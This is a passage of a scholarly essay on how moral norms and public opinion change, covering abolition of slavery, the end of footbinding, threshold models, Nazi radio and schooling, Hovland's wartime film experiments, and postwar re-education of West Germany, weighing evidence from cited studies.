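Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Moral Capital* (2006), asked why the British movement against slavery began when it did. Many Britons had disliked slavery for decades without acting. Brown argued that the American Revolution changed this by starting a quarrel over which side truly stood for liberty, which made opposing slavery a way to prove one's virtue. If he is right, what changed in the 1780s was mainly that Britons became more willing to act on a value they already held.

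The philosopher William MacAskill draws on this work in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to argue that abolition was not inevitable. Slavery had existed in most agricultural societies, including rich and sophisticated ones, and the campaign against it grew from a small group in unusual circumstances. MacAskill thinks that without such a movement, slavery might plausibly still be legal in much of the world.

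Drescher's figures support only part of this argument. They show that slavery was profitable in 1807, but not that it would have survived another two centuries of industrial growth and slave revolts. But Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both used forced labour on a vast scale, so industrial growth does not reliably end it. With only one history to examine, no one can say how likely abolition was. The argument that abolition could have happened at a different time is much stronger than the argument that it might never have happened.

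### Footbinding as a convention

Footbinding began among the Chinese elite around the tenth or eleventh century and spread down the social scale. When a girl was about six, her mother bent the smaller toes under the foot, wrapped the foot tightly, and kept it wrapped for years. Manchu rulers tried and failed to abolish the custom in 1665 and again in 1847. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, Mackie (1996) tried to explain why such a harmful custom lasted for centuries and then ended within a generation.

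In Mackie's account, footbinding was a convention of the marriage market. Parents believed that no respectable family would accept a bride with natural feet, so a family that stopped on its own would ruin its daughter's prospects. Most families would have been better off if everyone had stopped together, but no family could safely stop first. A custom like this can survive even where most people oppose it. Mackie cites a 1980 survey of Somali university students about female genital cutting, which he considers the same kind of convention. About 60% of both the women and the men wanted to abolish it, but 66% of the women and 50% of the men planned to have it done to their own daughters.

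Missionaries founded the first society against footbinding in 1874 for their converts. Members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The pledge about sons helped ensure that daughters with unbound feet could find husbands. Chinese reformers took up the idea and in 1897 founded the Anti-Footbinding Society, which eventually had 300,000 members.

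Mackie shows how pledges and propaganda work together in a diagram, which some invented numbers can replace. In a town of 100 families, n families choose natural feet. Each choice has a value to a family that depends on n:

binding = 0.5n

natural feet = n − 20

If every family binds, binding is worth 0 and natural feet are worth −20, so no family changes. If 20 families change together, each gets 0, the same as before, and the members of any larger group gain. But while fewer than 40 families have changed, a member could do better by secretly returning to binding, so the pledge has to be public. The tipping point is 40 families. Above it, natural feet are the better choice for everyone, and the remaining families change too.

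Now suppose that the first 20 families persuade the town that binding is more harmful than people had thought. The value of binding falls by 5 and the value of natural feet rises by 10. The two choices are then equally good when n − 10 = 0.5n − 5, or n = 10, so the 20 families who have already pledged are more than enough to tip the whole town.

The best-known evidence of a sudden collapse in footbinding comes from Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing. Mackie, citing the sociologist Sidney Gamble, gives the share of women with bound feet as 99% in 1889, 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. These dates make sense only as years of birth, because many women still had bound feet after 1919. Cartwright (2017) notes in *Foot-Binding* that a 1929 survey of more than 500 Tinghsien families found bound feet on nearly all women over 40 and on about half of all women and girls.

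Among girls, the share with bound feet fell from 94% to zero over 20 birth years, or 47 percentage points a decade. Since mothers began binding when a girl was about six, this happened between about 1905 and 1925. The change was still very fast, but it came later than Mackie's dates suggest. In Tinghsien, most of the fall came well after reformers founded the national societies in the 1890s, and some came after the new republic banned footbinding in 1912.

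Mackie also predicted that pledges could help end genital cutting in Africa. In 1998 he learned that villages in Senegal had invented the same technique without knowing of his article, and that it was spreading. Evidence from Sudan fits the theory less well. Charles Efferson and colleagues reported in 2015 that families who cut their daughters and families who did not lived side by side in many of the 45 communities they studied. If cutting were strictly a marriage convention, each community should have moved towards one practice or the other.

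### The value of girls' handwork

In *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, the anthropologists Bossen and Gates (2017) offer an economic explanation. Girls in villages spun cotton, wove cloth and made other goods at home, often for sale, and binding kept them sitting at this work. When factories began to sell yarn and cloth more cheaply, the girls' work lost its value, and so did binding. The story of one woman they interviewed in Shaanxi fits both this explanation and the one based on marriage. She remembered her mother binding her feet in a field when she was seven. Her mother told her that otherwise no family would want her as a bride, then took her home and made her spin.

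Surveys of elderly village women allow some tests of whether footbinding improved a woman's marriage prospects. In *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (2012), the anthropologist Melissa Brown, with Bossen, Gates and Damian Satterthwaite-Phillips, examined the marriages of 7,314 women. Nearly all the women they interviewed had married, although only 66% of those married by 1949 had ever had bound feet. Outside Sichuan province, binding gave a woman no clear advantage in marrying into a richer family. Brown told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that binding was associated with marrying into a richer family in only two of 28 counties, although the women believed that binding was for marriage.

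These results count against the idea that binding brought a better match in the twentieth century, but they are weaker evidence against Mackie's theory. The women belonged to the last generations with bound feet, and many married after the convention had begun to break down. By then, a family with an unbound daughter could find families willing to accept her as a bride. The theory also depends on what parents expected, and parents could go on binding for years after their expectations stopped being true.

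The direct evidence for the handwork theory is modest. After controlling for county, birth year, family wealth and other factors, Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips (2018) found in *Economic correlates of footbinding* that girls who made goods for sale or wages were 1.24 times as likely as other girls to have had bound feet in a sample from 11 provinces, and 1.05 times as likely in Sichuan. Girls with bound feet did not spin more each day than the others. Comparing girls within the same county also hides much of the effect Mackie's theory predicts, because a convention would make neighbouring families behave alike. In a review of Bossen and Gates's book, Lin Jiao objects that their study omitted marriage as a variable, so it cannot show which motive mattered more.

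The evidence on the campaigns is more damaging to Mackie's argument, at least for the countryside. He acknowledges that the women Gates interviewed almost never remembered any propaganda against footbinding. In the 2018 study, girls who had heard of a government ban were as likely to have bound feet as those who had not. But a girl's knowledge is a poor guide to what her parents knew, and this finding is about bans rather than pledges.

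Taiwan provides a better test because the Japanese colonial government kept detailed records. *Sweet Unbinding* (Cheng, Fan and Wu, 2021) reports that the share of women there with bound feet fell from about 68% in 1905 to 11% in 1920. The fall was too fast to be explained by older women dying and girls growing up with unbound feet, so many adults must have unbound their feet, which was painful. Before 1905, official campaigns discouraged parents from binding their daughters' feet but persuaded few grown women to unbind their own.

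Sugarcane farming then boomed, and it needed far more female labour than rice did. To separate the effect of cane from other differences between townships, Cheng and colleagues used the railways that sugar companies built only to carry cane. They estimate that an increase of one standard deviation in the share of land under cane raised the share of women who had unbound their feet by 18.9 percentage points. According to Taiwan Insight's *The Rise and Fall of Chánzú* (2024), the government also banned footbinding in 1915 and forced about 63% of women with bound feet to unbind them. The ban applied everywhere, so it explains the difference between townships only if officials enforced it more strictly where cane grew.

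Cheng and colleagues also found support for the marriage motive. The Hakka, a minority in Taiwan, did not bind feet or seek brides with bound feet. Women of the Hoklo majority were less likely to have bound feet where they had more Hakka neighbours. *The Shaping of a Gender Norm* (Fan and Wu, 2023) similarly found that in mainland China, competition for husbands encouraged binding and the cost of losing women's labour discouraged it.

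The marriage convention best explains why families who disliked binding still did it, and economic change helps explain why villages gave it up at different times. Pledges probably mattered among converts and in the cities, where binding ended first. But the cities also got factories first, so the evidence there does not clearly separate the effect of pledges from that of economic change.

### Thresholds and committed minorities

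Mackie's diagram treats all families as alike. In a model the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978, people differ in their threshold, the number of others who must act before they will. If ten families have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the family with threshold 0 gives up footbinding without waiting for anyone. The family with threshold 1 then stops too, which is enough for the family with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have stopped.

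If one family's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first family still stops, but no other family will follow just one example, so the other nine keep binding. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6. The two villages would look almost the same in an opinion survey, especially if people hid their views, yet the custom disappears in one and survives in the other. This makes sudden changes in norms hard to predict.

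In 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues tested how large a minority has to be to overturn a convention. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, pairs of participants saw a picture of a face and each person typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Once a group had settled on a name, members secretly working with the researchers began typing a new one in every round. These committed minorities made up about 15% to 35% of their groups. Those below about 25% failed, and those at or above it generally won over most of the others.

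The 25% figure is a poor guide to moral questions. Participants had no reason to prefer one name to another except the money they earned by agreeing. They met at random, and nobody was as committed to the old name as the minority was to the new one. People who argue about slavery care about the answer, mix mostly with those who agree with them, and face opponents who are just as determined. In Centola and colleagues' model, the tipping point also changes if people remember more of their past encounters. The experiment is closer to footbinding, where families did need to coordinate, but a bride's family risked far more than a few cents.

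### Campaigns without control of the channel

Unlike the propagandists of the twentieth century, the campaigners in Britain and China could not silence their opponents. West Indian planters and merchants had money, seats in Parliament and pamphlets of their own. After 1793, the government's restrictions on meetings also hurt the abolitionists. The Chinese societies did not control the schools or the press. Governments joined in later, and in Taiwan the colonial state led the campaign, but in Britain and mainland China private associations built support before the law changed.

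British opposition to the slave trade also continued after Parliament banned the trade in 1807. When a peace treaty in 1814 allowed France to continue its slave trade for five years, about 750,000 people in Britain signed petitions in protest. In France, where there had been no comparable popular movement, the revolutionary government abolished slavery in 1794 and Napoleon restored it in 1802. Napoleon had strong reasons of his own, but he also faced little organised opposition at home.

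Footbinding did not return either, despite decades of war and several changes of government. Pressure alone had often produced only temporary change. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips report that many village women unbound their feet to avoid a fine and bound them again once the danger had passed. The lasting change came when mothers stopped binding their daughters' feet. An unbound girl could then marry as easily as anyone else, so her family had no reason to resume the practice, whatever they privately thought of small feet.

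## Propaganda up to 1945: Nazi radio, Nazi schooling and the first controlled tests

During the First World War, governments tried to shape public opinion through newspapers, posters, films and speeches. Many people concluded afterwards that propaganda could make a population believe almost anything. After 1933 the Nazi regime went further than those governments had. It controlled the press, the radio and the schools, and could silence anyone who disagreed. In the 1940s American social scientists began to test propaganda with experiments and repeated interviews, and found much weaker effects than many people had assumed.

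### The reputation of wartime propaganda

When the United States entered the war in 1917, its government set up the Committee on Public Information, which sent about 75,000 volunteers to give short patriotic speeches in cinemas and other public places. British newspapers printed stories of German atrocities, some of them false. Journalists and politicians exposed several of the false ones in the 1920s, which left many readers feeling manipulated by their governments.

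The political scientist Harold Lasswell studied the war's propaganda in a 1927 book and called it "one of the most powerful instrumentalities in the modern world". A year later Edward Bernays, who had worked for the American committee before becoming a public relations consultant, argued in *Propaganda* that a few experts already shaped much of what the public bought and believed. Hitler praised British war propaganda in *Mein Kampf* and wanted Germany to learn from it.

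Lowery and De Fleur call this mood the "legacy of fear" in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*. It accompanied a theory now known as the magic bullet, which held that modern people had few close ties to one another, so a message would reach each of them directly and affect them all in much the same way.

The evidence for this was poor, because nobody had compared people who saw the propaganda with similar people who did not. Some of the most confident witnesses also had reasons to exaggerate. Bernays was selling his services, and German nationalists preferred to blame their defeat on enemy lies rather than on their own generals.

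### Radio for and against the Nazis

German radio allows such a comparison because its political content changed abruptly twice and some places received it much better than others. Broadcasting began in 1923 and at first carried little politics. In 1929 the government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy since 1919, introduced pro-government political news, and the Nazis got almost no airtime. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and the Nazis then used the radio to campaign for the election of 5 March, the last in which other parties could compete.

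Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2013), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used radio signal strength to measure how easily people in each area could listen, then tracked the vote in areas with better and worse reception from one election to the next. Comparing areas in a single year would be misleading, because those with good reception were often more urban. But lasting differences like this should have affected the vote before 1929 too. If a gap in the vote opens when radio news turns against the Nazis and narrows when the Nazis take control of it, the broadcasts are the most likely cause.

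Radio reduced the Nazi vote by an estimated 4.1 percentage points in September 1930, when the party won 18.3%. In March 1933, after five weeks of broadcasts under Nazi control, it added an estimated 2.9 points. The party's share had risen from 33.1% to 43.9% since the previous November, so radio accounts for roughly a quarter of that gain. Stormtroopers attacked the Nazis' opponents throughout the country during the campaign, but this would distort the estimates only if the violence was worse where radio reception was good.

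These figures allow a rough estimate of the persuasion rate. About a quarter of German households had a licensed radio in early 1933. If the 2.9 points came only from these households, the broadcasts raised the Nazi vote among listeners by 0.029 / 0.25, or nearly 12 points. About 59% of voters would not have voted for the Nazis without the broadcasts, so the persuasion rate was 0.116 / 0.59, or about 20%. This is at the top of the range that DellaVigna and Gentzkow found for partisan news.

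The 1930 estimate, that radio cut the Nazi vote by 4.1 points, is harder to accept at face value. It implies that the Nazis would have won 22.4% of the vote without radio. Only about a fifth of households had a licensed set that year. Even if the news had put off every listener who would otherwise have voted Nazi, the party would have lost only 0.2 × 22.4, or about 4.5 points. The estimate is therefore too high unless many people without a set heard the news from neighbours and friends, or radio owners were unusually drawn to the Nazis.

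Radio also cannot explain the Nazis' rise. Their share of the vote grew from 2.6% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932, before they controlled the radio. Hitler's speeches may not explain it either. In a 2018 study of hundreds of his public appearances between 1927 and 1933, the political scientists Peter Selb and Simon Munzert found that these appearances made little difference to the local vote. The exception was the 1932 presidential runoff, which followed a very short and one-sided campaign.

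Once in power, the Nazis promoted a cheap radio set, and by 1939 more than half of German households had a radio. Adena and colleagues find that broadcasts helped the party recruit members while it consolidated its dictatorship. Later broadcasts led ordinary Germans to commit more antisemitic acts and denounce more Jews to the authorities, but only in places with a long history of antisemitism. Where antisemitism had historically been weak, people with better reception denounced fewer Jews.

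Broadcasts can increase such acts by coordinating people, without changing anyone's mind. People who already hated Jews could learn from the radio that the state would protect them and that their neighbours had heard the same message. Adena and colleagues infer that there was persuasion as well, because denunciations fell where antisemitism had been weak. News that the state welcomed denunciations might have had no effect there, but it should not have reduced them. The fall suggests that listeners judged the message against what they already believed, and that some turned against it.

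The inference is reasonable, but it is based on what people did, and denouncers often had private motives, such as a grudge or the hope of getting a neighbour's flat. Researchers studying radio during the 1994 Rwandan genocide also have to separate persuasion from coordination.

### Children who grew up under the Nazis

Most radio listeners were adults, but schools and the Hitler Youth, which all young Germans eventually had to join, reached people whose views were still forming. Voigtländer and Voth (2015) note in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* that 45 of the 105 pages in the Hitler Youth's official training handbook dealt with racial ideology. Teachers put the subject into every part of the curriculum. One example in *Taught to hate* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015), a shorter account of the same research, is a mathematics exercise. It gave the number of people in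 Germany and the number of Jews, called the Jews aliens, and asked pupils to work out the percentage, which was less than 1%.

To find out whether these lessons lasted, the two economists used surveys from 1996 and 2006, more than fifty years after the regime fell. The surveys included seven questions about Jews, answered on a scale from 1 to 7. The sample was 5,300 people with German parents and grandparents in 264 towns and cities.

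Respondents counted as committed antisemites only if they chose one of the two most hostile answers to each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they are partly responsible for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims for financial gain. About 4% of all respondents met this definition, compared with about 10% of those born in the 1930s and about 3% of those born after 1950.

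Older people in these surveys are on average more antisemitic and less educated. After adjusting for education and other personal characteristics, Voigtländer and Voth still found that people born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely than everyone else to be committed antisemites. The gap was 3.9 percentage points when the comparison included only people born before 1950. Average opinion differed less. Across all seven questions, the 1930s cohort scored 0.35 points higher than everyone else (about 0.3 standard deviations) and 0.20 points higher than others born before 1950.

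About 90% of the 1930s cohort were not committed antisemites by this definition. The cohort made up 17% of the sample, so the 5.8 extra percentage points represent about one in a hundred of all respondents. It is remarkable that the effect was still visible after denazification and half a century of democratic schooling and news, and it may have been much larger in 1945. Germans also learned after the war that open antisemitism was unacceptable, so some respondents probably hid their views.

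Whether schooling caused this is less certain. Children born in 1939 were six years old when the war ended and had hardly started school. Voigtländer and Voth answer that children show ethnic prejudice before school age, and that Germans who grew up under the regime remembered hearing nationalist and racist ideas at five or six. But this cohort also shared other experiences, including bombing, flight, hunger and the loss of fathers, and comparing birth cohorts cannot separate the effects of these from the effects of schooling.

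A further difficulty is that the share of committed antisemites is not unusually high among men born in the 1920s. These men spent more of their youth under Nazi instruction than people born in the late 1930s, so they should include at least as many committed antisemites. Women born in the 1920s do have a higher share than other cohorts, and average opinion among both sexes born in that decade is more hostile.

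Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the most fanatical young men died in the war, because many volunteered for the Nazi SS's combat branch, the Waffen-SS, which had heavy losses. They support this with evidence that in places with more antisemitic activity, fewer men born in the 1920s survived to enter the sample.

This explanation requires a large difference in death rates. Suppose that 10 of every 100 men born in the 1920s became committed antisemites, that 30 of the 100 died in the war, and that 4% of the 70 survivors were committed antisemites. Then about 7 of the 10 antisemites must have died, compared with 23 of the other 90 men, which is nearly three times the rate. According to the military historian Rüdiger Overmans, about a third of Waffen-SS men died, only a slightly higher share than in the regular army. Deaths in the war may therefore explain part of the missing effect, but probably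 not all of it.

There is little evidence that other channels contributed. Voigtländer and Voth checked whether the extra antisemitism of the cohorts raised under the Nazis was greater in cities with more radio subscribers, cinema seats or Nazi party members per person. None of the three made a difference, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out large effects. They conclude that schools and youth organisations were probably the main cause.

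This is an argument by elimination, because Nazi schooling was much the same everywhere and no group of German children grew up without it to serve as a comparison. The result does not contradict the findings on radio. Adena and colleagues measured what people did within a few years of the broadcasts, while the surveys measured what people who had been children under the Nazis believed half a century later.

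### Old prejudice and new propaganda

Both studies found that Nazi propaganda worked best where people were already hostile to Jews. Voigtländer and Voth measured earlier hostility by the votes for openly antisemitic parties in national elections between 1890 and 1912. These parties were small nationally but won more than 40% of the vote in some districts. In surveys from 1996 and 2006, nearly 8% of respondents were committed antisemites in the third of places where these parties had done best, compared with just over 2% in the third where they had done worst.

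The cohorts who grew up under the Nazis differed even more from place to place. Where antisemitic parties had won no votes, being born in the 1930s raised the probability of being a committed antisemite by an estimated 4.3 percentage points. Where those parties had averaged 10% of the vote, it raised the probability by about 8.3 points (4.3 + 0.1 × 39.9). Earlier prejudice thus nearly doubled the effect, but the estimates are consistent with propaganda having some effect without it.

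Parents may have made the difference, because they could reinforce or contradict at home what their children heard at school. Voigtländer and Voth quote a former member of the Hitler Youth who thought that children had no chance unless their parents dared to pass on their own opposition, and that few parents did.

Places where the 1930s cohort included the most committed antisemites also had more committed antisemites among people born after 1945, and even among those born after 1975. This holds after controlling for votes before 1914, so Nazi indoctrination may have added to what later generations learned from their elders.

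The roots may be much older. In a 2012 study, the same economists found that towns where people murdered Jews during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350 were more likely to have attacks on Jews in the 1920s and gave the Nazis more votes in 1928. The link was weaker in cities with a lot of long-distance trade. Other economists reported in 2019 that places with strong support for the Nazis in 1933 also gave more votes to the Alternative for Germany, founded in 2013, after the party moved to the far right.

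Links over such long periods need caution, because two maps can easily match by chance, as Zhao showed for the Reformation. The link between votes around 1900 and surveys around 2000 is easier to believe, because it spans only three or four generations and concerns the same prejudice throughout.

### What else won consent

Historians have long doubted that propaganda explains much of the support for the Nazi regime. In his 1983 essay "How effective was Nazi propaganda?", Ian Kershaw distinguished between messages that built on what people already wanted and messages that did not. Many Germans wanted national revival, feared communism and were ready to admire a strong leader, so propaganda about Hitler worked very well. Propaganda was much less successful at persuading workers that class differences had disappeared, or at turning Catholics against their clergy.

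Kershaw relied on secret police reports about the public mood and on reports that informants smuggled out to the exiled Social Democrats. Both sets of reports were biased, but they agreed on many points. He concluded that most Germans did not share the leadership's obsession with Jews but were largely indifferent to what happened to them, which was enough for the regime's purposes.

Kershaw and the media historian Clemens Zimmermann also point to successes that won consent without much help from propaganda. Unemployment fell from about six million in early 1933 to under one million in 1937. Hitler regained the Saar, sent troops into the Rhineland and annexed Austria, all without a war, and later defeated France. People who remained opposed risked prison, a concentration camp or death. Much of the public enthusiasm was preference falsification, though nobody can say exactly how much.

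Voters responded to visible achievements. In another study, Voigtländer and Voth compared the results of the November 1933 and August 1934 referendums and found that opposition to the regime fell more in districts where it was building motorways. Propaganda probably contributed, since newspapers and newsreels presented the motorways as proof that Hitler had ended the slump, but the construction they publicised was real.

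After the defeat at Stalingrad in early 1943, Germans found official promises of victory harder to believe, because the news no longer matched their own experience. A thesis by Kirwin on the public's response to wartime propaganda describes how they relied on rumours, foreign radio and soldiers' accounts from the front. Listening to foreign stations had been a crime since 1939, but people did it anyway, so even a police state did not fully control what they heard. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier later used the German case in a general argument that people are hard to fool.

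The sceptics' case concerns why the regime was popular overall, which terror, jobs and conquests can explain because they affected the whole country. The statistical studies compare areas with good and bad radio reception, so they don't measure the effect of anything that influenced both equally. They show that radio changed some votes and some behaviour, but not how much of the regime's total support came from propaganda.

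### The American army's film experiments

The United States had its own reason to study persuasion during the war: millions of recruits knew little about the events that had led to it, and the army wanted them to understand why they were fighting. In 1942 the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, asked the Hollywood director Frank Capra for a series of documentaries. Lowery and De Fleur report that Capra quickly produced *Why We Fight*, a series of seven films of about 50 minutes each.

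A team of psychologists under Carl Hovland tested the films. Some units saw a film and comparable units did not, and the men later filled in anonymous questionnaires that did not mention the film. Unlike earlier writers on propaganda, Hovland's team could therefore compare men who had seen a film with similar men who had not.

A Social Science Research Council summary from June 1949, when the results were about to appear as *Experiments on Mass Communication*, reports that the films consistently produced large gains in the men's factual knowledge, more limited changes in their opinions, and little or no change in their motivation. After *The Battle of Britain*, for example, far more men knew how the Royal Air Force had protected its planes on the ground, but the men were hardly more willing to fight.

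The effects on opinion and motivation may have been so small for several reasons. Most soldiers already believed the war was just, which left little room for improvement. The comparison group had read newspapers and heard speeches with much the same message, so the experiments measured only what one film added to these. And a recruit's willingness to fight depended on his fear, family and comrades, which a film about Britain in 1940 could not change much.

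Hovland's team questioned some men a few days after they saw one of the films and others after about nine weeks. By nine weeks, the men had forgotten many of the facts, but some of the changes in opinion had lasted and a few had grown. This delayed growth became known as the sleeper effect. One explanation was that soldiers at first discounted the film as propaganda, but later remembered its argument and forgot where they had heard it.

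Hovland and Weiss (1951) tested this idea by giving people identical articles attributed to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. At first the trusted sources changed more opinions, but four weeks later the difference had largely disappeared. Later experiments often failed to find a sleeper effect. A 2004 review found that it occurs mainly when the argument is strong and people learn only afterwards that the source is unreliable.

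Another of the army experiments compared one-sided and two-sided messages. Both versions argued that the war against Japan would last a long time after Germany's defeat, but the two-sided version also gave the opposing arguments. The Social Science Research Council reports that it worked better on men who initially disagreed and on more intelligent or better educated men. The two-sided version worked worst on less educated men who already agreed.

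In 1953 Arthur Lumsdaine, one of the original researchers, and Irving Janis tested whether people kept a new opinion after hearing the counter-argument. Those who had first heard only one side mostly gave up the opinion, while those who had heard both sides were much more likely to keep it. A government that controls the channel can keep counter-arguments out while its control lasts, but these results suggest that it may also leave people badly prepared for them when that control ends.

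### Erie County and the limited-effects view

For *The People's Choice*, first published in 1944, Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet (1968) studied voters in Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential election. According to Lingua Franca's *Do the People Choose?*, they interviewed a cross-section of voters every month for the six months before the election and once after it. The main panel had about 600 people.

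Franklin Roosevelt was running for a third term against the Republican Wendell Willkie. Between May and October, the campaign reinforced the existing choice of about half of the panel. Another 14% were undecided at first, then chose the party that people of their income, religion and place of residence usually supported. Only 8% switched parties. Lowery and De Fleur report that most of these converts had been weakly attached to their first choice, took little interest in the campaign, and belonged to groups that favored different parties.

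People also mentioned conversations about the election more often than anything they had read or heard on the radio. The researchers had not planned to study this, but changed their questions when they noticed it. They proposed a "two-step flow of communication", in which ideas often pass from the media to "opinion leaders", who follow politics closely, and from them to everyone else. This contradicted the magic-bullet theory, which had assumed that the ties between people hardly mattered. Friends can adapt an argument to the listener, and people trust them because they don't seem to be campaigning.

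By 1960, when the sociologist Joseph Klapper reviewed the research, many scholars held that mass media mainly reinforce what people already think. This became known as the limited-effects view. Later studies of political campaigns have often supported it. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and concluded that campaign contact such as visits, calls and advertisements has, on average, no effect on whom Americans vote for in general elections. Contact long before the election sometimes had effects, but these had usually faded by election day.

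The Erie County study could not rule out larger effects under other conditions. Both parties were campaigning, so their efforts may have cancelled each other out. Lowery and De Fleur report that most of the country's newspapers supported the Republicans, while Roosevelt used the radio very skillfully. Almost everyone in the county could follow both, so there was no unexposed group to compare against. Six months was also too short to show how years of news might have shaped the loyalties that voters already had in May.

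Later research on American radio of the same period used a better comparison. Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest with many millions of listeners, supported Roosevelt at first but attacked him in the 1936 campaign. A county's exposure to his broadcasts depended on terrain and distance from the transmitters. The economist Tianyi Wang reported in 2021 that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered Roosevelt's share of the county's vote by about two percentage points. In the late 1930s Coughlin became openly antisemitic and sympathetic to the Nazis. Places with more exposure to his programme were also more likely to have a branch of the German American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation.

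## Re-education after 1945: West Germany and Japan

In 1945 the Allies occupied Germany and Japan, whose governments had spent years teaching obedience, national superiority and war. The occupiers controlled the press and broadcasting, changed what schools taught and removed many officials of the old regimes. West Germany and Japan both became stable democracies. American interviewers began to survey Germans within months of the surrender, so the German record shows how much people's views changed during the occupation and how much later.

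### Questionnaires, tribunals and newspapers

The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each governed one zone of Germany. At Potsdam in the summer of 1945, the Allies agreed to remove Nazis from public life and replace them with people who could help build democratic institutions. This purge became known as denazification, and each power carried it out differently.

The Americans carried out the most extensive denazification. They interned people suspected of serious crimes, dismissed Nazi Party members from their posts and made every adult in their zone fill in a questionnaire about the past. By early 1947 they had removed about 292,000 people from public or important private positions. In the British and French zones, only senior public employees had to fill in questionnaires. *Democracy and Retribution* (Capoccia and Pop-Eleches, 2019) explains that both governments wanted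 to keep the administration and the economy working.

From 1946, tribunals staffed by members of the new German democratic parties took over most cases. The accused had to prove their innocence. Each tribunal placed people in one of five categories. "Major offenders", the most serious category, could face hard labour or even death. "Fellow travellers", the fourth, usually paid a fine or lost rank at work, and the fifth was for people the tribunal exonerated. *Trying Perpetrators* (Capoccia and Pop-Eleches, 2024) reports that more than 3.5 million Germans faced proceedings in the three western zones. Amnesties ended many cases early, but almost a million people were convicted.

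Many Germans thought the denazification system unfair. Tribunals often dealt with minor party members first and reached the most important cases only after the rules had softened. *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) describes a Bavarian district where 8,000 of the 40,000 inhabitants had belonged to the Nazi party. The head of the district and his associate stamped every questionnaire "nothing prejudicial known". By 1948, more than 80% of the civil servants the American military government had dismissed were back at work. In 1951, 94% of Bavaria's judges and prosecutors were former Nazis.

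The Allies also controlled the channels of influence. They ran the radio stations and set up youth groups to replace the Hitler Youth. Dalton notes in *Changing Political Cultures*, a chapter of a textbook on German politics, that the Allies gave newspaper licences only to people with strong democratic views. In the American zone, soldiers made many Germans visit concentration camps or attend screenings of films about them, but could not stop people from looking away.

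Schools got new curricula and textbooks, but most German states kept the old system that sent children to different kinds of school at about the age of ten. Historians long considered the occupation's school reforms a failure. *Learning Democracy* (Puaca, 2009) questions that view, because West Germany had become a stable democracy within two decades and its schools may have contributed.

### "A good idea badly carried out"

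The Office of Military Government, United States (OMGUS), began regular surveys in October 1945. One question asked whether National Socialism had been a bad idea or a good idea badly carried out. In eleven surveys between November 1945 and December 1946, an average of 47% chose "a good idea badly carried out" and 41% chose "a bad idea", according to German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey of Trends in German Public Opinion (1945–47)*. A later summary, *OMGUS Survey of Trends in German Public Opinion (1945–48)*, gives an average of 52% for "a good idea badly carried out" in 1947.

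Young adults viewed National Socialism most favourably. In August 1947, 68% of respondents under 30 called it a good idea badly carried out, compared with 55% of all respondents, according to *OMGUS Survey of Trends in Attitudes toward National Socialism (1945–47)*. This fits the evidence on Nazi schooling, since most of the younger group had spent part of their youth under the regime.

The question offered only two choices, so someone who hated the war but remembered the end of mass unemployment could easily pick "a good idea badly carried out". The answers therefore do not mean that half of Germans were still Nazis. Only 12% said they had trusted Hitler until the end of the war, and Dalton puts the share of unrepentant Nazis at about one in six.

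People also had reasons to hide Nazi sympathies from interviewers who worked for the occupying army. One experiment was a rough test of whether they did. Interviewers asked half of a sample whether, before the war, they had agreed that areas with large German minorities should become part of Germany. They asked the other half the same question but added that Hitler had often said so. In the first group 36% said they had agreed, and in the second 39% did. On the claim that "international Jewry" alone would profit from the war, the figures were 14% without Hitler's name and 11% with it. If fear of seeming a Nazi had strongly affected the answers, naming Hitler should have made a clear difference. But the experiment would not detect people who hid their views whether or not the question mentioned Hitler.

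Support for Nazi ideas did not fall during the first two years of occupation, whatever its true level. The economy may be part of the reason. Food was the main worry of 17% of people in the American zone in 1945 and of 53% in early 1948. The Soviet Union was also becoming the new enemy, which made it easier to look back favorably on Nazi anticommunism. All Germans lived under occupation, so nobody can tell whether support would have been higher without the new newspapers and the films.

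Denazification soon became unpopular. The share of people satisfied with it fell from 57% in March 1946 to 34% in December, and to 17% by 1949. Yet in January 1949, two-thirds of Germans still thought it important to hold to account those who had furthered National Socialism. Their most common complaint was that the tribunals treated minor party members too harshly compared with major ones. By contrast, about eight in ten thought the Nuremberg trial of the Nazi leaders was fair.

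### The slower change in West Germany

In 1949 the three western zones became the Federal Republic of Germany, where American officials continued their surveys until 1955. In *Political Perspectives in Germany*, Merritt (1980) concludes from these surveys that by the mid-1950s most West Germans had rejected the Nazi organisations and leaders, accepted their new political institutions, and wanted to put the Nazi era behind them.

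The polling institute at Allensbach, on Lake Constance, asked many of the same questions for decades. Its figures show how differently various attitudes changed.

| View | Earlier survey | Later survey |
|---|---|---|
| It is better for a country to have several parties | 53% (1950) | 76% (1956) |
| Germany should have a monarchy again | 32% (1951) | 11% (1965) |
| Germany was best off between 1933 and the war | 42% (1951) | 10% (1963) |
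| Bismarck did more for Germany than anyone else | 35% (1951) | 18% (1964) |
| Without the war, Hitler would have been one of the greatest German statesmen | 48% (1955) | 32% (1967) |

By 1978, 92% of West Germans preferred having several political parties. Dalton reports that only a bare majority preferred a democratic system in the early 1950s, but by the mid-1960s almost everyone agreed that democracy was the best form of government. The monarchy never recovered its appeal. Logan's *8 percent of Germans want a monarchy* describes a survey for the magazine *Stern*, taken after the death of Queen Elizabeth II, in which fewer than one in ten Germans wanted a monarchy.

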